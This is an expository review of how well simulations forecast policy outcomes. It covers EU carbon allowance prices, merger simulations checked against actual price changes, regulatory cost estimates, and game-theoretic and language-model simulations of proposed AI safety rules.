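### Forecasts of the allowance price

The allowance price is an input to COMPETES, set at €0, €10 or €20. Sijm and colleagues list eight forecasts of this price that banks and consulting firms published in 2003 and 2004, before the market opened. Six include a central estimate. These range from €5 to €15 for the first trading period, 2005 to 2007, and from €7 to €28 for the second, 2008 to 2012.

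From January to July 2005, the allowance price ranged from €6 to €30 and averaged about €15. Five of the six central estimates for the first period were €10 or less, which was much too low. But governments had issued more allowances than companies needed, and companies couldn't save them for the second period, so by 2007 allowances were almost worthless and the same estimates were much too high.

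The European Commission's 2008 modeling projected a price of about €30 in 2020, the last year of the market's third period (2013 to 2020). The price stayed below €10 for most of the years from 2012 to 2017. It averaged about €25 in 2020, but only after a reform that the modeling had not included.

*Intertemporal emissions trading and market design* (2019) attributes the long slump in allowance prices to the recession and to policies promoting renewable energy and energy efficiency, which reduced emissions regardless of what allowances cost. Companies could also use credits from projects that cut emissions in other countries, which added to the supply.

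A simplified example shows how these three causes can produce a large error in the forecast price even if the model is right about companies' behavior. Suppose companies would emit 110 tons without a carbon price, and the government issues 100 allowances. The first ton costs €3 to cut, and each further ton costs €3 more than the one before. Companies have to cut 10 tons, so a modeler forecasts a price of €30, the cost of cutting the tenth ton.

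| Change after the forecast | Tons left to cut | Allowance price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | €30 |
| A recession lowers emissions by 4 tons | 6 | €18 |
| Subsidized wind farms lower them by 2 more | 4 | €12 |
| Companies use 2 foreign credits | 2 | €6 |

The modeler overestimated emissions by only about 6%, but forecast an allowance price of €30, five times the actual price. The price depends on the gap between emissions and the supply of allowances, and a small percentage error in either of these large numbers produces a large percentage error in the gap. Companies still respond to the allowance price as the modeler assumed, so a forecast of the pass-through rate would still be right. But using the €30 forecast to predict electricity prices would overestimate the increase by a factor of five.

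The real market was also very sensitive to supply. Sijm and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the allowance price would rise by €3 if the supply of foreign credits fell by 20 million tons, less than 1% of the 2.2 billion allowances issued each year. The same analyst estimated that a 20% rise in the price of gas would add €4, because more power stations would burn coal.

Some of these causes were easier to foresee than others. Few forecasters could have known when a recession would come. But governments set renewable energy targets and limits on foreign credits, so a modeler can include these in advance. The modeler still can't know how fully countries will meet the targets or how many credits will be available.

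### How far ahead companies plan

From the second period on, companies could bank allowances for later years, and the supply was due to keep shrinking. A company that looked far enough ahead should therefore have bought cheap allowances during the slump, which would have supported the price. *Emissions trading with rolling horizons* (Quemin and Trotignon, 2019) suggests that companies did not look that far ahead.

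In the model, companies plan over a fixed number of years. Each year they work out the cheapest way to comply over that period, carry out only the first year of the plan, and then make a new one with updated forecasts. Suppose companies emit 100 tons a year unless they make cuts, and have 30 banked allowances. The government issues 100 allowances this year and five fewer each year after that. Companies that plan three years ahead see a total shortage of 15 allowances, which their banked allowances more than cover, so they make no cuts and allowances have no value. Companies that plan ten years ahead see a shortage of 225. After using their banked allowances, they still have to cut 195 tons, or about 20 a year, so allowances are already valuable.

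Quemin and Trotignon calibrated the model to the number of allowances that companies banked from 2008 to 2017. The model fits the data if companies plan about 12 years ahead and want a return of 3% a year. It fits about equally well if they plan over an unlimited horizon and want 7%. In both cases, the simulated bank is typically within about 50 million allowances of the real one.

Quemin and Trotignon chose between the two versions using the prices of contracts for allowances to be delivered in later years. These prices imply a return of roughly 3%, which favors the version with the shorter, 12-year horizon. That version also reproduces yearly price changes about twice as well as the other.

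They also offer evidence they call anecdotal. Power companies typically aim to secure allowances for 80% of their expected emissions one year ahead, 40% two years ahead and 20% three years ahead. In a 2014 survey, 30% of market participants thought the carbon market would no longer exist after 2020. This evidence suggests that many companies looked only a few years ahead, so the 12-year figure is better read as an average that makes the model fit than as a typical company's planning horizon.

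### The Market Stability Reserve

The European Union responded to the surplus by creating the Market Stability Reserve, which takes allowances out of the auctions when companies have banked too many and returns them when there are too few. According to *EC review of the EU ETS market stability reserve*, the law passed in 2015 and the reserve began operating in 2019.

Under rules agreed in 2018, if the surplus was above 833 million allowances, the reserve withheld 24% of it from the following year's auctions. With a surplus of 1,600 million, for example, it would withhold 384 million. If the surplus fell below 400 million, the reserve would release 100 million. From 2023 on, the 2018 reform also canceled any allowances in the reserve beyond the number auctioned the year before. If the reserve held 2,000 million allowances and governments had auctioned 600 million the year before, 1,400 million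 would be canceled. The reform also reduced the yearly supply faster from 2021, by 2.2% of a fixed baseline a year instead of 1.74%.

Before the reform, the usual models implied that a reserve without cancellation would not change total emissions, because it would eventually return every allowance to the market. Companies with unlimited foresight would have little reason to respond to the delay unless they ran short of allowances before the reserve returned them.

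Companies with short planning horizons respond differently. Suppose that in the example above the reserve withholds 21 allowances this year and returns them five years later. Companies that plan ten years ahead still have to cut 195 tons, so their plans don't change. Companies that plan three years ahead don't take the return into account, so their expected shortage rises from 15 to 36, which is more than their bank of 30. They now have to cut 2 tons a year, which gives a price to allowances that were previously worthless.

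The actual price rose from about €8 to about €25 during 2018, before the reserve had withheld anything. Quemin and Trotignon's model produces an increase of similar size if companies plan about 12 years ahead and understand how the reserve will work. It does so with or without the cancellation rule, which has almost no effect in the model until the 2050s.

This result is a backtest, because the paper appeared in August 2019 but its calibration used data only up to 2017. Quemin and Trotignon simulated companies that fully anticipate the reserve's effects and companies that do not anticipate them at all. The real price increase fits the first kind, but nobody could have known in 2017 which kind to choose. The journal version, Quemin and Trotignon (2021), also reproduces the higher prices, but it is a weaker test because its calibration includes 2018.

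Short horizons are only one possible explanation. In other models, delaying auctions affects the price because companies dislike risk or because the delay changes their investments.

The explanation matters for policy because, with the cancellation rule, the model's reserve lowers total emissions by about 5 billion tons if companies have unlimited horizons and about 10 billion if they have short ones. Nobody can check these figures soon, since the simulated reserve keeps taking in allowances for two to three decades. In *Using Supply-Side Policies to Raise Ambition*, Quemin (2020) used a similar model to argue that the European Union could use the reserve to tighten its climate policy. But in *Intertemporal emissions trading and market design*, Quemin and Trotignon had called the reserve a "temporary patch" because in their simulations it removed some of the old surplus but responded little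 to later falls in demand.

### Comparing models with surveys and simple forecasts

Even without a change in the rules, the allowance price is hard to forecast. *Forecasting the Price of Carbon with Macroeconomic and Financial variables* (Bastianin, Mirto and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical models on inflation-adjusted monthly prices from December 2018 to September 2023. The models extrapolate from past prices, emissions, industrial production and other data rather than simulating companies. The paper compared them with a forecast that the price would not change.

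| Statistical model | Error compared with the no-change forecast, 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, emissions and industrial production | 5% larger | 6% smaller |
| The same, with production replaced by a summary of 20 indicators | 6% larger | 6% smaller |
| All 20 indicators included separately | 21% larger | 21% larger |

The first two models also correctly predicted whether the price would be higher or lower a year later in 79% of cases. But two other models had the same score, and the price rose for most of the period, so all four may have predicted an increase nearly every time.

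Professional forecasters did not do much better than the no-change forecast. Bastianin and colleagues found that the errors of analysts at the London Stock Exchange Group, a financial data company, were almost the same as those of the no-change forecast (correlation 0.95). The company also surveyed between 60 and 119 traders, regulated firms and other market participants each year from 2020 to 2022. Neither these participants nor the model with the summary of indicators predicted the steep rise in prices in 2021 and 2022.

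The model did at least indicate that such high prices were possible. It gives a range of likely prices as well as a single forecast, and in 2021 and 2022 the actual price was near the top of that range. The price was outside the model's 95% range only in March 2021. In late 2022 and 2023, when the market was calmer, the analysts' forecasts were closer to actual prices than the model's.

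## Results across many predictions: merger simulations and regulatory cost estimates

Each case so far concerns a single market, and a different choice of cases could have made simulation look better or worse. Mergers provide a larger sample. Economists often use game-theoretic models to predict how much prices will rise if two competitors merge, and researchers can later compare those predictions with the actual price changes. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 101 mergers. The predicted price changes were typically too large, but the simulations identified the mergers with large price changes better than simpler methods did.

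Merger simulations help authorities decide whether to approve or block a deal, rather than whether to adopt a new market rule. They are still a close test of game-theoretic prediction, because a merger changes who owns the products and may leave everything else largely unchanged. There are also many mergers to study. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2009) report in *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement* that US authorities carried out about 71 major merger investigations a year in the preceding decade.

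### How a merger simulation works

*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025) describes merger simulation in three steps. First, the researcher estimates how each product's sales depend on its own price and its rivals' prices. Second, the researcher assumes how the firms compete and works out what their costs must be. Researchers usually assume the Bertrand model, which resembles the Cournot model except that firms choose prices instead of quantities. Finally, the researcher assigns the merging firms' products to a single owner and solves for the new equilibrium prices.

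Suppose two firms sell competing brands, and each brand's sales are 20 − 2 × its own price + the other brand's price. Both brands sell for $12, so each firm sells 8 units. If a firm raises its price slightly, then for each dollar of increase it gains $8 on the units it still sells but loses 2 sales. If $12 is already the most profitable price, these effects must cancel out, so the firm must make $4 in profit on each unit. A researcher can therefore infer that a unit costs $8 to make without seeing the firms' accounts.

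After the merger, one of every two lost sales goes to the other brand, which now has the same owner. Raising prices therefore costs the owner less than before, and the simulation predicts that the price of both brands will rise about 17% to $14, the most profitable level.

The prediction depends heavily on how the firms are assumed to compete. If the firms had been colluding all along, a price of $12 would imply that a unit costs $4, and the merger would change nothing because they already acted as one seller. Both assumptions, competition and collusion, fit the pre-merger data exactly.

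The merger could also make production cheaper. If it cut the cost of a unit from $8 to $4, the merged company would leave the price at $12. Researchers can include such savings in a simulation, but the standard version holds costs constant and leaves out advertising and product changes. In *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, Weinberg and Hosken (2008) have the impression that many competition officials and lawyers therefore treat simulated price increases as upper limits.

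### The test on 101 mergers

Bhattacharya and colleagues studied only mergers in consumer packaged goods. They compared full simulations with two kinds of shortcut that authorities use to decide which mergers need attention.

The first, called a structural presumption, relies on market concentration, measured as the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. A merger between firms with 10% and 20% of a market raises this sum by 400, whether or not customers see their products as close substitutes.

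The other kind approximates the merger's effect without solving for new prices. *Upward Pricing Pressure as a Predictor of Merger Price Effects* (Miller, Remer and colleagues, 2016) studies one version. In its simplest form, this version multiplies the share of lost sales that would go to the merger partner by the partner's profit on each sale. In the two-brand example, this is half of $4, or $2. That happens to equal the full price increase, but usually it won't, because the shortcut ignores how firms react to each other's new prices.

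Full simulation beat both shortcuts, so solving the whole game was worth the effort, even though its numbers were typically too high.

An earlier study by three of the same five economists helps explain why the predictions were too high. In *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) used sales records from tens of thousands of stores to compare prices for the same products in the same areas before and after large US mergers. Where possible, they used areas where the merging companies sold very little as a control group. They included every relevant deal above $280 million instead of picking mergers that had attracted attention.

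In the latest version of that study, Bhattacharya and colleagues put the average price change between −0.6% and 1.0%, depending on the method. Price changes varied widely across mergers, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points, so prices must have fallen after many of them. But a standard simulation of a merger between two competing brands can't predict a lower price, because it assumes no cost savings. Its predictions will be too high on average if mergers often reduce costs.

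Selection may have made the simulations look less accurate than they are. Researchers can only measure the effects of mergers that went ahead, and authorities try to stop the most harmful ones. The 2023 study estimates that US authorities act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5% or 6%. When a merger with a large simulated price increase went ahead, officials may have had a good reason to expect a smaller increase, such as a new competitor about to enter the market. The simulations might have been more accurate for the mergers that authorities blocked.

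### Ranking well and missing the size

A model can correctly rank mergers by how much they raise prices and still be far off on the size of every increase. The figures in this example are invented.

| Merger | Simulated price change | Actual price change |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | −1% |
| B | +8% | +1% |
| C | +12% | +3% |
| D | +20% | +7% |

The simulation ranks the mergers in the correct order, but its predictions are off by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Predicting 2.5% for every merger would reduce the average error to 2.5 points, but it would not identify which mergers are more concerning.

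Which forecast is more useful depends on the decision. The simulation correctly identifies D, so it is the better choice for an authority with enough staff to investigate only one merger. But an authority that used it to block every merger with a predicted increase above 5% would wrongly block B and C as well.

In this example, the actual change is always half the simulated one, minus 3 percentage points. An authority that noticed the pattern could correct the next forecast, turning a simulated rise of 16% into a prediction of 5%. This correction requires a record of similar mergers and works only if the next merger follows the same pattern.

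### A forecast for Swedish painkillers

Most tests of merger simulation are backtests. But in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven tested a prediction from a simulation they had run for the Swedish competition authority while it was deciding whether to approve a merger. GlaxoSmithKline planned to buy AstraZeneca's Swedish nonprescription painkiller business. The two companies were the only ones in Sweden selling paracetamol, which accounted for 42% of painkiller sales.

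The preferred simulation predicted that the merging companies would raise prices by 34%, or by 28% if all firms in the market were already coordinating to some extent. The authority approved the merger in April 2009 anyway. It expected new competitors to enter when the government ended the state pharmacy monopoly, and it noted that one simulated scenario with large cost savings showed no significant price increase.

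Prices rose by 42% within about a month of the merger and stayed high for the two years that Björnerstedt and Verboven studied. Compared with rival painkillers, the increase was 35%, almost exactly as predicted.

That match is less exact than it looks, because the model predicts that rivals will also charge more when the merging firms do, which makes them a poor control group. In the published version of the study, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016) report that some rivals raised prices by more than 10%, more than the model had predicted. If the merger caused part of that increase, its effect on the merging firms' prices was larger than 35%. The pharmacy reform could also have affected prices in those two years.

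The model was less accurate about how the increase would be divided between the two sellers. It predicted a much larger increase for GlaxoSmithKline, the smaller seller, but both raised prices by about the same percentage. Björnerstedt and Verboven had not looked at this prediction during the investigation, so it counts as a backtest.

Even so, the simulation was a much better guide to the outcome than the authority's own expectation of new competition. Because the predicted increase was so large, at 34%, the simulation could be off by several percentage points and still support the right decision.

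### Motor oil, syrup and tampons

Predictions of smaller price changes have been less reliable. Weinberg and Hosken backtested simulations of two US mergers from the late 1990s, one combining the motor oil brands Pennzoil and Quaker State and the other combining Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth, two of the three leading breakfast syrup brands. In *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations*, Weinberg (2011) tested a simulation of Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands.

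| Merger | Simulated price increase | Measured price increase |
|---|---|---|
| Motor oil | Mostly under 5% | 4% for Pennzoil, 8% for Quaker State |
| Breakfast syrup | Mostly 5% to 20% | None |
| Tampons | About 1% | At least 5% |

The measured figures for motor oil are relative to stores' own brands. Without that comparison, the increases are 2% and 6%.

Weinberg and Hosken chose these two mergers because they seemed ideal for simulation, with well-established products, few brands, and no recent entry by new competitors. The simulated price changes for motor oil were often close to the measured ones and correctly showed a larger increase for Quaker State than for Pennzoil. But an authority that challenged every merger with a simulated price increase above 5% would usually have made the wrong decision in both cases, allowing the motor oil merger and challenging the syrup merger.

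Lower costs don't plausibly explain why syrup prices didn't rise as predicted. The cost of making syrup would have had to fall by about 18%, which is implausible for a product that is mostly corn syrup with an artificial flavoring. Customers' preferences changed after the mergers, but most of the error remained when Weinberg and Hosken repeated the simulations with later demand data.

The simulated price increases depended heavily on one assumption about demand. In one version of the model, the researcher has to choose the size of the potential market, which is how much syrup people might buy if they all wanted it. Weinberg and Hosken mainly assumed one serving per person per month. With one serving a week, the simulated increases for the merging brands were only 1.4% and 1.7%, and with one serving a day they were below 1%. When the assumed market is larger, more of the model's customers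 who leave a brand give up syrup altogether instead of switching to the brand that now has the same owner. Weinberg and Hosken admit that any choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a researcher could not have told from the pre-merger data that the predictions were wrong.

*Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2013), the published version, reaches the same overall result, with simulations that were too high for one merger and too low for the other. Its reversed ranking is only weak evidence against the 2026 finding, because random guessing would rank two mergers correctly half the time. A sample of 101 mergers provides much better evidence about ranking.

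### Airlines and the assumption about competition

*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2006) found that standard simulations generally gave inaccurate forecasts of fare increases after five US airline mergers in the 1980s. According to Weinberg and Hosken's summary, fares rose 7% to 30%, and the predictions were off by an average of 9 or 11 percentage points, depending on the demand model. The simulations predicted the largest increase for the merger of Northwest and Republic, which had the smallest. Fares rose most after Continental merged with People Express, although the predicted increase was one of the smallest.

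To find the source of the errors, Peters added information from after the mergers to the model. Most of the unexplained change in fares came from the airlines' side of the market rather than from passengers' demand. Peters concludes that an important part of the error arose because airlines did not compete in the way the model assumed. It is hard to tell how large that part was because the model infers costs from prices, so a fare above the prediction could mean either that airlines competed less or that flights cost more to run. An earlier version of the paper was more favorable to the simulations, reporting that the change in ownership alone could account for a large part of the fare increases.

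Assumptions about competition have worked well in some markets. In California's electricity market, the Cournot assumption fitted prices well for most of the period that Puller studied. Weinberg and Hosken describe Rojas's study of a large increase in the US beer tax. A tax increase is closer than a merger to the policies in earlier sections. Models in which brewers competed on price predicted the change in beer prices well, but models in which they colluded did not.

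Chiang and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a model of competition in advance. They trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model, on data from many airline routes to estimate how fares depend on demand, costs and who owns the airlines. They used it to predict fares after American Airlines merged with US Airways in 2013.

| | Average fare increase | Median fare increase |
|---|---|---|
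| Standard Bertrand simulation | 6.66% | 1.45% |
| Neural network | 2.16% | 2.05% |
| Measured | 2.92% | – |

On average, the standard simulation predicted more than twice the actual fare increase. Chiang and colleagues emphasize the medians, which make the simulation look slightly too low, but the averages are the fairer comparison because the actual increase was measured by comparing average fares with those of a control group. The simulation's average was higher than its median because it predicted very large increases on a few routes. The neural network did better on both measures.

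The network's advantage depends on training data from similar markets. Airlines compete on thousands of routes with different numbers of rivals, so the data already include examples of what happens when there is one fewer competitor. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that a theory-based model may work better when a merger would create a market unlike any in the past.

Airlines can also respond to a merger by changing their flights. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (Li, Mazur and colleagues, 2022) includes this response by letting each airline choose between nonstop and connecting service before it sets its fares. A rival that starts nonstop flights after a merger would limit the fare increase. But an airline may offer only connecting flights on a route for reasons such as high costs or few customers at its end of the route, so it may not switch to nonstop service even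 if fares rise. When the model took this into account, its predictions matched what researchers had observed after real mergers.

### Estimates of what regulations will cost

Government agencies usually estimate the cost of a new regulation before adopting it. These estimates are simpler than merger simulations. An agency typically lists the equipment or other changes that firms will need, estimates the cost of each, and adds them up.

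Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulatory cost estimates with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them US environmental and workplace safety rules. The estimated total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. Estimates of unit costs, such as the cost of cutting a ton of pollution, were more accurate. For rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, unit cost estimates were often right, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high.

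An agency's estimate of total costs can be wrong even when its estimate of unit costs is right, because it also has to predict how much firms will do in response. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a filter that costs $2 million, for a total of $2 billion. It is right about the price, but 300 factories have already switched to a cleaner fuel for other reasons, and 100 ignore the rule. Only 600 buy the filter, so the total is $1.2 billion and the agency's estimate is two-thirds too high.

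Harrington and colleagues found that agencies misjudged what firms would have done without the rule and assumed that every firm would comply. The first error affected the sulfur dioxide forecasts, because cheap western coal was already reducing emissions.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as taxes or tradable permits, were an exception. Agencies consistently overestimated their unit costs as well, often because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had anticipated. A cost-minimizing model has this weakness when its list of options is incomplete, and the problem is more serious when a rule lets firms choose how to comply.

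A rule that costs less in total than predicted may also achieve less than predicted. In the filter example, the rule cost $800 million less than expected because 400 fewer factories installed filters, so it also removed less pollution than the agency had promised.

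## Simulations of proposed AI rules

Researchers began modeling races between AI developers in 2013, more than a decade before the European Union adopted its AI Act. Later models added regulators, users, journalists and evaluators, and in some of the newest ones language models play the firms. Most of these studies examine how a rule could succeed or backfire. None of the simulations below predicts what real developers will do by a certain date, so nobody can check them against what happened, the way economists have checked merger simulations.

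### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' level of "enmity" ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

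If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

with an upper limit of 1. When maximum capability and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, and halving the enmity brings it down to 60%.

In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two racing teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A rule that made teams reveal their progress could therefore increase the danger in the model, although the model doesn't include a regulator.

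### Copying what pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which models imitation instead of calculating an equilibrium. Developers in the model tend to copy what has worked for others. Pairs of developers race over multiple rounds for a large prize, and in each round they also share a smaller benefit from selling their current products. A safe developer pays a cost in every round. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works faster, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Others may also discover its unsafe work in any round, in which case it earns nothing from sales.

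In the main examples, the prize is 10,000, the benefit per round is 4, safety costs 1 per round, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. The formulas give the following average payoffs per round for a race of 100 rounds with a 50% chance of discovery.

| Developer | Payoff against a safe rival | Payoff against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, 20% risk of disaster | 121.0 | 61.2 |
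| Unsafe, 60% risk of disaster | 60.5 | 30.6 |
| Unsafe, 90% risk of disaster | 15.1 | 7.7 |

At a 60% risk, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones only 30.6. But a developer that abandons safety against a safe rival earns 60.5 and leaves the rival with 1.8. (The safe developer gets none of the prize even if the unsafe one suffers a disaster, an assumption that makes safety less attractive.)

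The simulated population has 100 developers. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where e is about 2.718. The probability is 50% if they earn the same, 73% if the other earns 10 more, and 99% if it earns 50 more. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. A third strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, doesn't change the conditions below.

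When the prize is much larger than everything else, two conditions determine whether a safety rule helps. Two unsafe developers finish sooner than two safe ones, so each earns speed × (1 − risk) times as much per round. Safety is therefore better for both if the risk is above 1 − 1/speed. Whether safety spreads by imitation depends on what each strategy earns against both kinds of rival. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Safety spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed).

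With a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers choose unsafe development even though they would all earn more if they were all safe, so a safety rule helps. Above 78%, they choose safety without a rule. Below 33%, everyone in the race earns more from unsafe development, so a rule that prevents it does harm.

"Harm" here means a lower average payoff for the developers. In the main version, a disaster lowers the payoff of only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report the same thresholds when other developers share the loss. A regulator who also counted damage to the public could justify a safety rule at lower levels of risk.

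The thresholds also depend on how much faster unsafe development is than safe development, a number not taken from real developers. If unsafe development is three times as fast, the thresholds become 67% and 89%, and a rule that helped at a 50% risk does harm instead. When the prize is very distant, sales matter more than winning, and most developers choose safety without a rule. In some of these long races, encouraging more risk gives a better outcome in the model. Regulation is needed over a wider range when there are more competitors.

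Later models in this family share assumptions, so agreement among them is weak evidence. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies unequal developers but keeps the earlier model's prize of 10,000, benefit of 4 and thresholds.

### Journalists in place of a regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses imitation to study what happens without government regulation. Users can adopt every AI product, adopt none, or follow a news outlet's advice. One kind of outlet investigates developers and is usually right, but users pay for it, while the other kind is free but only guesses. The table uses one of the paper's settings, in which the investigative outlet is right 90% of the time.

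| User's strategy | User's payoff if product is safe | User's payoff if unsafe | Developer's payoff if safe | Developer's payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt none | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Adopt all | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follow the investigative outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Follow the outlet that guesses | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

When most users follow the investigative outlet, safe developers earn far more than unsafe ones, so safe development spreads. Once nearly all products are safe, users do better by adopting every product and not paying for the news. Unsafe developers then earn 0.40 and safe ones 0.30, so unsafe development spreads again until users return to the investigative outlet.

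These cycles do not always start. In a model with an infinitely large population, 38.6% of nearly 1.2 million starting mixes of strategies led to a state in which every developer was unsafe and no user adopted AI. In an agent-based version with 100 users and 50 developers, random experiments let the population escape this state. Whether journalism can rescue a collapsed market therefore depends on the modeling method.

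The cycles have no length in months or years, so they can't be compared with events. In another evolutionary model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), users choose how often to check an AI system's output. The regulator is only a setting that determines how much unsafe developers lose.

### Which firm should a rule cover?

Many AI products are made by two firms, a creator that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to compare safety requirements for one or both of them. In this game, the regulator sets the requirements, the creator does its work, the specialist then adds to it, and the two firms share the revenue.

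In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the product's final safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the firms split equally, and adding x units costs a firm x². The formulas come from the paper, but the numbers are invented.

| Requirement | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
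| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Creator must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With a requirement of 1.8 for the specialist, the creator can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference, and the product ends up less safe than with no rule. A requirement of 2.5 would not have this effect, since the specialist would lose money unless the creator contributed. When the rule covers both firms, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more.

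Laufer and colleagues show that a weak rule that applies only to specialists backfires in a wide range of settings, provided that the creator would have spent something on safety without the rule. In the fuller version of their model, products also differ in performance, and the firms bargain over their shares of the revenue. But a firm can only comply or leave the market. It can't break the rule, move abroad or redesign its product so that the rule no longer applies.

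### A simulated market for AI evaluations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed of these simulations, an agent-based model in which six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The model also includes an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. Each developer divides its budget between research, safety and product development. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator.

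Developers compete on standard tests called benchmarks, but they can improve their scores without serving customers better. In their main experiment, Dave and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the evaluator keeps its questions and scoring weights private. In the runs with language models, this narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three.

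One of the three is a clinical reasoning test that mainly measures knowledge. In the simulation, the private version gives more weight to reasoning, which developers have improved to score well on other benchmarks. Scores rise even though the models have not become more useful to customers.

The developers' reactions to secrecy contribute little to this result. In the runs with fixed rules, the change in scoring weights alone accounts for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap. But the developers' earlier investments do matter, since the same calculation with their starting abilities gives the wrong direction for three benchmarks.

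The researchers label each assumption as calibrated, anchored to evidence or stipulated. For example, they anchored the difference between public and private tests to data on real benchmarks, but stipulated how much each benchmark depends on each of six abilities. That stipulation affects every simulated score. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

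The paper also hasn't tested an AI law yet. It outlines how to add disclosure requirements like those in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, as well as audits of voluntary safety commitments, but reports no runs with them. The model has six permanent developers and one worldwide jurisdiction, so it would leave out developers that respond to a law by moving or closing.

### Language models as firms and regulators

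A modeler who uses a language model as a player doesn't have to write a decision rule, but the choice of language model can then determine the result. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a developer, a regulator and a user. If the user adopts the product, the developer earns 3.5 by complying, while breaking the rules earns it 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one.

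In one version, users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. In single-round games, this made the GPT-4o players more trusting and compliant. With Mistral Large, users tended to reject AI, developers broke the rules and regulators didn't enforce them. Results from the two models would have led a policymaker to opposite conclusions about whether to publish regulators' track records.

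Neither model consistently matched the game-theoretic predictions. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the players combine the payoffs with what they learned in training about real companies and regulators. If so, such a simulation may partly repeat published opinion about AI companies.

Some evidence suggests that language models can stand in for people. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting how AI will affect jobs, reports that they reproduce the qualitative findings of classic economic experiments. It recommends using them alongside existing methods to generate and test hypotheses. But this is a weak test, because those results may have been in the models' training data. It is also a test of individual behavior, while an AI developer's response to a law comes from executives, lawyers and engineers who know the company's finances.

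A model's assigned role can also matter more than its incentives. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had language models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, polluting was the industrialist's most profitable choice. With role descriptions, the models almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they had a full table of payoffs. Two of the four models reached it 65% to 90% of the time, but only when the descriptions were removed and the payoffs were visible. The other two still did not reach it under those conditions.

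All four were small open models, and stronger ones may follow payoffs more closely. The experiment also compares the players with an equilibrium rather than with real industrialists. But a simulated developer told to be "responsible" could comply with a rule for reasons unrelated to the penalties.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test against real events. The researchers collected 1,260 AI policies and asked language models to predict whether a bill would pass, whom a policy would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. They gave the models only evidence they had dated to before each decision.

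Giving each affected group its own simulated agent made the predictions worse. A single prompt covering all the groups scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, at distinguishing benefit from harm. Most of the correct answers for that comparison came from another language model's reading of expert analyses, so the test mainly measures agreement with experts. In predicting whether 99 bills passed, a model that read only the text scored 80%, the average of its accuracy on bills that passed and its accuracy on bills that failed. A simple rule based on whether the bill was US federal scored 86%. Giving the model information about earlier events raised its score to 89%.

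None of these scores measures whether a model can predict what developers themselves will do. In one case that involved developers' actions, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed partnering with each other, but according to the records, the two companies contributed separately to a federal program.

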